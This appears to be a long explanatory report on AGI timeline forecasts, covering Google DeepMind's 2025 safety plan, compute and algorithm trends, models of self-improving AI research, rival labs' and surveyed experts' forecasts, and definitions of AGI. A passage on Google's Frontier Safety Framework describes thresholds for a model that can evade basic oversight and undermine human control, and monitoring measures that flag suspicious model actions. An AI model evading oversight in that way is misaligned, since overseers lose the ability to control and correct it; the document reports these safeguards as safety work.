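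| Forecast | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | median 2052, 15% by 2036 |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | median 2040, 15% by 2030 |
| Davidson, 2021 | AI that does virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person | 8% by 2036 |
| Davidson, 2023 | Transformative AI | median 2043 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2047 |
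| Metaculus, October 2024 | AI passes a long Turing test | 80% by 2029 |

None of the medians is earlier than 2040. Only the Metaculus figure strongly favors an early date, and it is for a test of conversation. Three judges each interview three people and one AI for two hours each, and the AI passes if at least two judges take it for a person. A system could pass without matching the top 1 percent of skilled adults at anything else. The paper nevertheless calls this perhaps the best example of support for short timelines. The other forecasts don't settle the probability of Exceptional AGI either, since they are for different events and the newest was already more than a year old.

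The paper's other argument for a wide range is that people are bad at forecasting technology. In 1960 Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel Prize, wrote that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. A 2015 analysis of 95 AI predictions found that experts contradicted one another, that their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, and that forecasters clearly tended to put AI 15 to 25 years in the future. DeepMind's founders fit this pattern. Legg's mean was 19 years away when he published it, and Hassabis remembers a plan of "around 20 years".

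### Computing power up to 2030

Shah and colleagues take 2030 seriously mainly because the resources behind AI progress could keep growing until then. They assume that developers will continue to use the current approach, which they define broadly as adding computing power and data, exploiting them through learning and search, and developing new algorithms that do so more efficiently. A new method of learning after training might well fit this definition, so they aren't claiming that today's models only need to get bigger.

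Google DeepMind tested the assumption over a five-year horizon, partly because that was as far ahead as it could make reasonably informed estimates. It expected the current approach to last longer than that. The 2030 date therefore partly reflects how far ahead it could estimate. Google DeepMind did not choose the date by extending a trend to the point where AI matches human ability.

The computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. For comparison, at their fastest, solar installations grew 1.5-fold a year, mobile phone adoption twofold and human genome sequencing 3.3-fold. To assess whether AI could keep up this pace, Google DeepMind used a 2024 study in which Epoch AI examined whether a developer could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 calculations in 2030, about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4. At fourfold growth a year,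 a 10,000-fold increase takes between six and seven years.

Epoch looked for four bottlenecks:

- **Electricity.** The run would need data centers drawing between one and five gigawatts, which the study expected the United States to be able to supply.
- **Chips.** The study projected enough for the equivalent of 100 million H100s, a thousand times as many as xAI put into its Memphis cluster in 2024.
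- **Data.** Online text was still growing, and developers could add images, video and sound.
- **Delay.** Each step of training takes a minimum time, which developers can offset only up to a point by processing more examples at once. The study didn't expect this to stop growth before 2030.

Companies would also have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. The paper notes that automating work would be enormously rewarding, since wages make up over half of the world's economic output, but that companies will probably spend the money only if the models built along the way keep improving. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues, including Legg, were less confident about the supply of text.

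Better algorithms multiply the effect of computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months. That is a gain of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8-fold a year. If both trends held for five years, the result would be

4^5 × 2^7.5 ≈ 1,024 × 181 ≈ 185,000

so a developer in 2030 could do what would have taken 185,000 times as much computing as the largest runs of 2025, had algorithms stood still.

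It is less certain how much this would improve AI's abilities. The authors consider it "strongly supported" that computing, data and algorithms drove past progress, and see "solid evidence" that all three can plausibly keep growing at the same rates. They see only "reasonable support" for the claim that further growth will bring meaningful improvements. Even those improvements might not amount to Exceptional AGI, and the authors don't estimate how much computing that would take. Legg's 2009 argument had the same gap, but it matters less here because the authors only needed to show that AGI by 2030 was plausible.

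They also considered how the assumption could be wrong. If progress under the current approach stalled, the dangers would mostly recede, and some of the safety work would be unnecessary. If researchers switched to a completely different approach, many of the plans would no longer apply. The authors think a switch is unlikely in the near future, because the industry has committed its chips, skills and money to the current approach. But they concede that rising costs give investors a reason to look for something cheaper.

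### Faster progress near human level

Their next assumption is that AI won't stop improving when it reaches the level of the best humans. Chess programs kept improving past that level. The best one had a rating of 3643 in 2024, against a human record of 2882, which gives the program an expected score of almost 99 percent. They also looked for a principled reason why AI should stop at human level and found none, though they admit this evidence is somewhat anecdotal. If they are right, a system that reaches Legg's minimal AGI may not take long to reach Exceptional AGI.

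It could happen especially quickly if AI systems took over AI research. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that better AI would then produce better AI in a runaway loop. They use a standard model of economic growth, in which *A* is the efficiency of AI software and *I* is the research effort that goes into it:

growth rate of *A* = θ × *A*^(−β) × *I*^λ

The number β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves, λ measures how well extra effort pays off, and θ is a constant. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers. Its effort is then proportional to its own efficiency, so *I* = *cA*, and the equation becomes

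growth rate of *A* = θ × *c*^λ × *A*^(λ−β)

Whether progress speeds up or slows down now depends on the ratio *r* = λ/β. Each doubling takes less time than the one before if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1. With β = 1 and λ = 1.2, for example, each doubling takes about 13 percent less time than the last. If the first took a year, the equation would imply infinitely many doublings in less than eight years, though real progress would hit some other limit first. With β = 1 and λ = 0.83, each doubling would take an eighth longer than the last.

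The best data come from chess programs, where one study estimated *r* at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The estimate is only slightly more than one standard error below 1, so it doesn't rule out a runaway loop. In four other areas, including computer vision and reinforcement learning, the middle estimates were above 1, but the data were too poor to be sure. The model is also crude. It leaves out the computing power researchers need for experiments, which makes it too optimistic, and holds the number of computers fixed, which makes it too pessimistic.

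Economists disagree just as widely. William Nordhaus put very rapid growth a century or more away, but Davidson's model gives a median of three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human cognitive work and AI that can do nearly all of it. On that estimate, if AI reached 20 percent in 2027, it could do nearly all cognitive work by 2030. At least some people at Google DeepMind take self-improving AI seriously as a reason to invest. Constantin notes that in August 2026 a DeepMind executive linked spending on AI to machines that improve themselves.

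The last assumption is that progress will be roughly continuous, which would give the company some warning. The authors expect AI's general abilities to rise fairly smoothly as computing, data and research effort increase. They found only a few cases in which models went from guessing to more than 90 percent correct on a task in a single step. The two they describe involved increasing training computing roughly tenfold or more. At fourfold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months.

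Progress that is smooth relative to research effort could still be very sudden on the calendar. If automated researchers did ten times as much work in a year, ten years' worth of small steps might take only one. The paper explicitly makes no assumption about how fast progress will be in calendar time. So the company expects to see intermediate systems before AGI, but it can't count on having long to react to them.

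### Measures and thresholds

Since AGI might come soon, Shah and colleagues favor an "anytime" approach, meaning safety measures that developers can quickly add to their current methods. In one such measure, two copies of a model look for flaws in each other's answers and explain them to a human judge. In another, a program that needs little computing power checks everything a model does and passes suspicious cases to a more capable program that needs more. A company can also limit access to a dangerous model to vetted users.

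The paper leaves out slower research, such as mathematical theories of how agents behave, that might make AI safer if there were time to finish it. It still describes this research as worth investing in. Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, called the plan an "admirable effort" but told Fortune (2025) that much more was needed.

The authors set aside the danger that a model's goals might drift as it learns on the job, partly because of a cited argument that AI will lag far behind people at learning new skills "for a long time". But learning new skills is part of their definition of Exceptional AGI. If they had thought Exceptional AGI likely by 2030, they would have had less reason to postpone this problem. The omission is another sign that 2030 was an early date they wanted to be ready for, not the one they most expected.

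The company's formal safety rules contain no dates for these forecasts. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Two of them concern the loop described above. A model reaches the first when people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at about the same cost.

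The framework recommends security level 3 for the first level, on a scale by the research organisation RAND that ranks how well a company protects a model from theft. It recommends security level 4 for the second, because anyone with the model and enough computers might quickly build something much more powerful. Version 3.1 also added lower "tracked" levels. A model reaches one of these when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

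Thresholds let the company act without agreeing on when AGI will arrive, but it still has to forecast AI progress. Because a model could cross a critical level between tests, Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly lower. How much lower depends on how fast AI is improving, and Google says it may test more often or move the thresholds if progress makes the margin too small. In effect, the company needs a good forecast for the next few months but can remain uncertain about 2030.

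Google promises to review the framework at least once a year, and has issued a new version every seven to nine months since the first, in May 2024. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the latest version an improvement but criticized it for relying on the company's own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. This is a serious weakness because the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold also want to release it.

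On 30 September 2026 Google held back its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. Limiting access in this way is one of the quick measures in the 2025 plan. Two weeks later Dragan and Popa (2026), who co-wrote that plan, presented the company's approach to the model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed the model against both the critical and the tracked levels.

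### The DeepMind Institute

The DeepMind Institute, which opened on 16 September 2026, uses much more confident language. Its home page introduces its launch essay with "As we near AGI". In the essay, Legg, Hassabis and Manyika wrote that they expected the gaps in today's systems "to be closed soon". This is a stronger claim than Legg and his co-authors made in April 2025, when they called powerful AI by 2030 plausible. Without a year or a probability, it is hard to say how much stronger.

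The essay also sets a high bar for AGI, which Constantin reports it defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. According to *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind, un groupe de réflexion*, the directors acknowledge that the technology still lacks consistency and creativity. Today's models fall short of minimal AGI, as Legg defines it, because they are inconsistent. Creativity is more a requirement of full AGI, so the two gaps may close at different times.

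However, the essay isn't a company forecast, because the DeepMind Institute publishes essays as their writers' views and warns that they "should not be read as Google's official view". Those views are hard to separate completely from the company's when the writers are Google DeepMind's chair, its chief AGI scientist and Google's president of research, labs, technology and society. But the 2025 plan can more reasonably be read as the company's position, because it sets out "Google DeepMind's approach" and the *Frontier Safety Framework* refers readers to it for details of the safeguards. Google DeepMind was vaguer still in early 2026, when its description of itself mentioned what AI and "ultimately" AGI might do "in the coming years".

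Some of the institute's first essays discuss what to do if time is short. Hassabis proposes an American-led body to test the most advanced models. Developers would at first submit them voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. InternetUA's *Google DeepMind запускає інститут* (2026) adds that under his proposal the United States could later require models to pass the tests before being deployed there, and that developers might coordinate a slowdown if the situation became serious enough. At the launch, Legg told the Financial Times that a call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow the release of new models was "worth considering". Like the thresholds, both ideas would let the industry respond to what AI can do without first agreeing on a date.

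### Google's other leaders

Google co-founder Sergey Brin has been more optimistic than Hassabis. At Google I/O in May 2025, Kantrowitz asked both men on stage whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030. Brin said before, and Hassabis said just after. A few weeks later, Pichai told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he also expected it slightly after 2030, but that progress by then would be so dramatic that the exact definition would hardly matter.

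The three answers differ by perhaps a year or two, less than Hassabis moved his own forecast that spring. Brin was closer to Legg, who gave an even chance by 2028, but Legg was using a less demanding definition of AGI. Brin also had a reason to name an early date. In a February 2025 memo obtained by The New York Times, he had told staff working on Gemini that the final race to AGI was under way and recommended working about 60 hours a week.

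Kavukcuoglu, who has run Google DeepMind day to day since August 2026, has given no widely quoted date for AGI. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented the new model as a tool for coding, office work and cyber defense. Hassabis now expects AGI before 2030, as Brin does, since the two to three years he gave in October 2026 end by October 2029.

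## What other laboratories and surveyed experts forecast

Brin's, Pichai's and Hassabis's forecasts differed by only a year or two in 2025, but forecasts outside Google vary much more. Some leaders of rival companies have predicted AGI several years earlier than Hassabis, while most surveyed researchers and forecasters think it is decades away.

### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers to forecast "powerful AI" rather than AGI. He means AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on long tasks by itself. Since millions of copies could run at once, he also calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This is a much higher standard than Legg's minimal AGI and fairly close to full AGI.

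In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. The second statement is much bolder, because the first gave only the near end of a range and could have been written by someone who thought 2035 more likely.

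In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further, and said he was repeating what he had written in 2024. But fifteen months had passed, so the earliest date had moved from 2026 to 2027. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported a "strong belief" that the country of geniuses would arrive within a year or two, but left out the possibility that it could take much longer.

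Amodei argues from a trend, as Legg did in 2009, but his trend is in what AI can do rather than how fast computers are. He cited a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete software tasks that take a person about four hours, with 50 percent reliability. If the exponential progress of the past decade continues, he wrote, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI is better than people at essentially everything. His trend is closer to what he is forecasting than Legg's supercomputer graph was, but there is still a large step from software tasks to Nobel-level work in biology or economics, where success is harder to check.

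Amodei's forecasts have slipped a little, by his own account. In August 2023 he told Patel that within two or three years a model might pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. In another interview with Patel in February 2026, he said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of that size is small for Legg, who first named his date in 1999, but it is large for a forecast that looked only two or three years ahead.

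Patel also asked why Anthropic didn't buy much more computing power if powerful AI was so close. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that he was confident about the technical milestone but less sure when the revenue would follow, and that even a slight miscalculation could bankrupt the company. This is sensible, because a company that buys computing power a year before the revenue arrives can fail. But it means that outsiders can't infer much from Anthropic's spending about how firmly he believes his dates.

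### OpenAI and Microsoft

The forecasts of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, are hard to compare with one another because they concern different events. In May 2023 he, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days". If that means two to three thousand days, the date would fall between early 2030 and late 2032.

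Windows Central's *Microsoft AI CEO predicts AGI within 7 years* credits Altman with a forecast of AGI in 2025. The source is probably a November 2024 interview in which Altman, asked what he was excited about for 2025, answered "AGI". He then said he was expecting a child, so he may have been joking. He was clearer in January 2025, when he told Bloomberg that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's presidential term, which ends in January 2029.

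*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of AI's near future published on 3 April, said that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. For Hassabis, it relied on his January forecast of three to five years, which he had already lengthened to five to ten. The three men therefore disagreed more than the scenario's readers would have thought.

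OpenAI's most precise date is a target. In October 2025, Altman announced that the company aimed to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and admitted that it might fail completely. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the first goal and kept the date for the second. Companies can set targets they will probably miss, so March 2028 isn't necessarily Altman's median forecast. An automated AI researcher could also fall short of AGI by either DeepMind founder's standard, though it might speed up the remaining work.

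OpenAI president Greg Brockman went from forecasting AGI to announcing it within a few months. In spring 2026 he said that the question of how far text models could go had been settled and that "it is going to go to AGI" (Big Technology, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). In August, OpenAI's chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, suggested on a podcast that society might already have entered an AGI era without fully recognizing it (Achiam and Jaffee, *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam*, 2026). Brockman made his announcement on 3 September, at a press briefing for the release of GPT-6 Astra.

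Brockman was more tentative at the GPT-6 Astra briefing than the headlines suggested. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met their definition. He said of the moment when AGI arrived, "I think it might be about this model," and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Spyglass (2026) quotes The New Stack's report of the briefing, in which he calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and says it is "not unreasonable to feel" that the era has begun. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) presented his remarks as a plain announcement that AGI had arrived.

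Brockman also said that Astra had "saturated" ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently an AI system handles unfamiliar problems. The group behind the test saw meaningful progress but was "not claiming that it is AGI", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (2026).

Suleyman, now at Microsoft, has shortened his forecast more than either of the founders who stayed. In 2016 he put general AI at least a couple of decades away. In late 2024 he said five to seven years, according to Windows Central, and doubted that Nvidia's newest chips would be enough. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI then barred it from pursuing AGI on its own, until a new agreement ended the restriction in 2025 (Fortune, 2025). When the Financial Times asked him about AGI in February 2026, he said AI was on track for human-level performance in most, if not all, professional tasks, and could automate most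 white-collar work within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft May Launch Its Own AI Model This Year*. The headline of Angelo (2026), *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, has "all" instead of "most". Even "all" would fall short of the definition in Suleyman (2025), *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, three months earlier, which was human performance at all tasks. Microsoft sells AI for office work, so he had a commercial reason to say that it would soon be very good.

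### Who moved their dates

| Person | Earlier forecast | Latest forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Oct 2023: 50% by 2028 | Nov 2026: 65% before 2028, minimal AGI | Higher chance, deadline a year earlier |
| Hassabis | May 2023: 2026 to 2033 | Oct 2026: late 2028 to late 2029 | Midpoint seven months earlier, after moving as late as 2033 |
| Amodei | Oct 2024: powerful AI as early as 2026 | Jan 2026: as early as 2027 | About a year later |
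| Altman | Jan 2025: AGI probably by Jan 2029 | Sept 2026: target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Unclear, because the milestones differ |
| Brockman | May 2023: expert-level AI conceivable by 2033 | Sept 2026: AGI reached, in his personal view | Up to seven years earlier |
| Suleyman | Late 2024: AGI between 2029 and 2031 | Feb 2026: most office work automated by Aug 2027 | Two to four years earlier, for an easier milestone |

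By 2025 both DeepMind founders were forecasting later dates than some of their rivals. Anthropic expected powerful AI by early 2027. Legg gave an even chance of reaching his much lower bar by the end of 2028, and he put full AGI between 2031 and 2034. Hassabis spent most of the year saying five to ten years, or 2030 at the earliest, a year after Altman's deadline. Hinton and Bengio had thought Legg "pretty crazy" for his early date, but he was now one of the more cautious forecasters at a leading laboratory.

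The gap between the forecasts had narrowed by November 2026, mainly because Legg and Hassabis moved theirs earlier while Amodei moved his later. Legg's 65 percent estimate applies to 2027, the year in which Amodei imagined his country of geniuses appearing. Amodei's forecast is for much more capable AI, though, since it would match Nobel laureates rather than a typical person.

Independent forecasters changed their minds much as Hassabis did. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows individuals with good track records, because an average can shift when different people answer. Three researchers connected with *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, moved their dates later during 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved theirs earlier in 2026. So Hassabis's swing was not unique to him or to Google's commercial position, and public evidence may explain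 part of it.

Many readers thought Kokotajlo and colleagues expected AGI in 2027, the same confusion that had followed Legg's two dates. In November 2025 the group added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

### Surveys from the time of Legg's posts

Around 2010, Legg's forecast was about two decades earlier than those of most surveyed experts. The closest comparison is a poll that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took at a machine intelligence conference on 16 January 2011 and reported in *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011). They asked respondents by what year they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence, "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". Kruel asked Legg nearly the same question that year.

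They collected 35 forms, about 41 percent of the possible total. They defined human-level machine intelligence as AI that can replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills.

Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016). They asked about AI able to do most jobs "at least as well as a typical human", on the assumption that science continues without major disruption. They received 170 replies to 549 invitations, which went to four groups: people at two conferences on AGI, people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, members of a Greek professional association, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

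| Who answered | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, to Kruel, 2011 | 1 | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| Oxford conference, 2011 | 35 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Müller and Bostrom, all groups | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| – AGI conferences | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| – Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| – Greek AI association | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
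| – Most cited authors | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

Legg's even-chance date is 22 years earlier than the median from the Oxford conference and the median from the most cited authors, but only 12 years earlier than the median of everyone Müller and Bostrom surveyed. The overall median is early largely because 72 of the 170 replies came from people at the AGI conferences. They believed in the goal enough to attend, and 65 percent of them answered, compared with 29 percent of the most cited authors. The 22-year gap therefore better describes how Legg compared with AI researchers in general.

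Legg's 50 percent date stood out more from the Oxford respondents' answers than his 10 percent date did. A quarter of the respondents gave a 10 percent chance by 2020 or sooner, and one said 2015, so Legg's 2018 was unusual but not extreme. None of them gave a 50 percent chance before 2030, so his 2028 would have been the earliest answer. His 90 percent date, 2050, would have tied with the earliest given.

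The different milestones explain only a small part of the gap between Legg's forecast and the surveys. Sandberg and Bostrom's milestone required scientific creativity, which Legg counts as part of full AGI. He later put full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Adding that to his 2028 forecast gives 2031 to 2034, which is still 16 to 19 years earlier than the Oxford median of 2050. Müller and Bostrom used a milestone much like minimal AGI, and the most cited authors they surveyed still said 2050.

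The surveys did not overstate how sceptical the field was. Sandberg and Bostrom left out of their medians two people who thought human-level machine intelligence was impossible, and warned that their poll covered "an already self-selected group". In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the answers of the 4 percent of respondents who said the chance would never reach 50 percent don't affect the published medians either.

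An earlier vote shows how unusual Legg's view was among established researchers. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI as a field, the organizers asked how soon machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people in the results, which Müller and Bostrom published, 50 chose more than 50 years and another 50 chose "never". Only three chose 11 to 25 years, the option that contained Legg's 2025. The phrase "every other aspect" sets a very high bar, but it can't explain such a lopsided vote.

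### Surveys since 2022

AI researchers moved their forecasts by more than Legg or Hassabis did in the same period. AI Impacts, a research project that since 2016 has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences, asked when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022, the combined answers gave an even chance by 2060. In October 2023, the combined answers of 2,778 researchers to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gave 2047. The date had moved 13 years closer in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT was released.

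The wording of the question affects survey forecasts even more than the year of the survey. AI Impacts also asked when machines could fully take over every human occupation, and the 2023 respondents gave an even chance by 2116. That is 69 years later than their date for tasks, although the two dates should be close because occupations consist of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns of such framing effects and of the possibility that optimists are more likely to reply. A single survey date for AGI is therefore no more reliable than a headline about Hassabis's forecasts.

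For 2026 the best comparison is a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It polled them between 20 April and 11 May and published the results in June. The question had two parts. The panelists first gave the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then the year in which they expected this if it happened. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets two conditions for AGI:

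- It outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks they do.
- It is commercially available and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert said 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047. The institute doesn't break down these answers by profession. 264 experts and superforecasters answered both this round and the first one in 2025.

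These dates assume that AGI comes this century, to which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 falls from 50 percent to 40 percent (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5 percent (0.8 × 0.625). That is halfway between the conditional forecasts of 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of two separate questions, but it shows that the experts were more doubtful than the 2050 date implies.

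In the same month, Hassabis forecast AGI in 2030, plus or minus a year. His date was 20 years earlier than the experts' conditional median, almost the same gap as between Legg's forecast and that of the Oxford conference in 2011. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had already found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of laboratory leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

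Part of the gap comes from the panel's demanding definition. A system could reach minimal AGI without beating the top tenth of lawyers, engineers and accountants at an affordable price. The definition also requires most of the panel to agree that a system has met this standard, which could take years. But Hassabis's definition is demanding too, so the difference in definitions is unlikely to explain all 20 years.

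The panel's record on shorter-term questions is a reason to doubt its later dates. In the spring 2026 round, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had already reached 3.1 hours. Todd, who joined the panel in 2025, predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI had reached 94 percent by September.

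The surveyed researchers missed by much more on open problems in mathematics. AI Impacts surveyed them in 2024 and later published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts had done better. Their median forecast was a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, though a quarter of them put the chance at 30 percent or less.

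Progress in mathematics may be a poor guide to progress in other fields, because a computer can check a proof and a model can practise on millions of problems. Most office work has neither advantage. Todd also found that most forecasters had correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026. The panel defines AGI in economic terms, so its members may have underestimated how soon AI would do well on tests and still be roughly right about when it can replace the best professionals in every occupation.

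## What would count as AGI

On Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, Legg said that some people tell him AGI is three years away and others say 15 or 20. When he talks to them, he often finds that they define AGI differently, and in some cases he agrees with them about what will happen. If he is right, some of the disagreement between forecasters is only about definitions, and putting those definitions on one scale should show how much.

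### Intelligence as a formula

Legg's earliest definition sets no human standard at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took well-known descriptions of human intelligence and boiled them down to an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then wrote this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

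- **π** is the agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program.
- **μ** is an environment, which takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. A game of chess is one example.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in the environment.
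- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **Υ(π)**, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score, its "universal intelligence".

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to each environment. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally, and each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about one in a million.

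Legg and Hutter justified these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test will say 10 comes next. A more complicated formula also fits those numbers and gives 58, but nobody would call that the intelligent answer. Because simple environments have more weight, agents that look for simple patterns score better on average.

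Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very badly. Suppose the rules of chess take 1,000 bits to describe. Even perfect play would add at most 2^(−1000) to the score, or about one part in 10^301, and Deep Blue can only play chess. A crude program that only records which actions have led to rewards in the past would score higher, because almost every environment has some pattern it can exploit.

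The measure captures the "general" in AGI well, but nobody can use it to determine when AGI has arrived. No program can calculate K exactly, so scores are always approximations. The formula also contains no human-level threshold, and nobody knows what a person would score. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale, unlike IQ, which compares a person with other people.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 critique of the measure, rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection is reasonable, since the weights largely determine which agent scores highest. An agent that was brilliant at running a hospital but poor at tiny artificial puzzles would score badly, although most people would find it more useful than one with the opposite strengths.

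### Minimal and full AGI

Legg calls a system a minimal AGI if it can do at least the cognitive things that people can typically do. He told Fry that a system meeting a lower bar would still fail at things we expect of people, and that many people would fail to meet a much higher one.

Legg also proposed a two-stage test. The testers first give the system a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which they know how well people typically perform. If it fails any, it isn't a minimal AGI. If it passes them all, a team of people then spends a month or two, or longer, trying to find a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. They may use any method they like, including looking inside the system. If they haven't found one after a few months, Legg would accept that the system is a minimal AGI for most practical purposes.

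Legg's test is much harder than its description suggests, because few people would pass it. Suppose it had 1,000 tasks, each of which 99 percent of people can do. The average person would fail ten. If failures on different tasks were unrelated, the chance of passing all 1,000 would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. People who are good at one task tend to be good at others, so more would pass, but they would still be a minority. To pass the test, a single machine would therefore have to do more than a typical person can.

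Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including what only extraordinary people achieve, such as new theories in physics and great symphonies and literature. Legg did not describe a separate test for it on the podcast. He was even less certain about superintelligence, and said every definition he had tried had some significant problem.

### Five levels

Legg also helped to write a more detailed scale. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, reviewed nine definitions of AGI and proposed levels similar to those that engineers use for self-driving cars:

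| Level | Performance on a wide range of non-physical tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person |

The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill. To be Competent at writing English, for instance, a system must match the median adult who is literate and fluent in English. A system reaches a level when it performs that well on most tasks, including learning new skills, and it may do better or worse on the rest. The levels are based on what a system can do, so it doesn't have to think like a person or be deployed.

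In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its competitors at the Emerging level. They thought that Legg's definition of AGI best matched the Competent level and that OpenAI's best matched the Exceptional level. OpenAI's charter, which METR dates to April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

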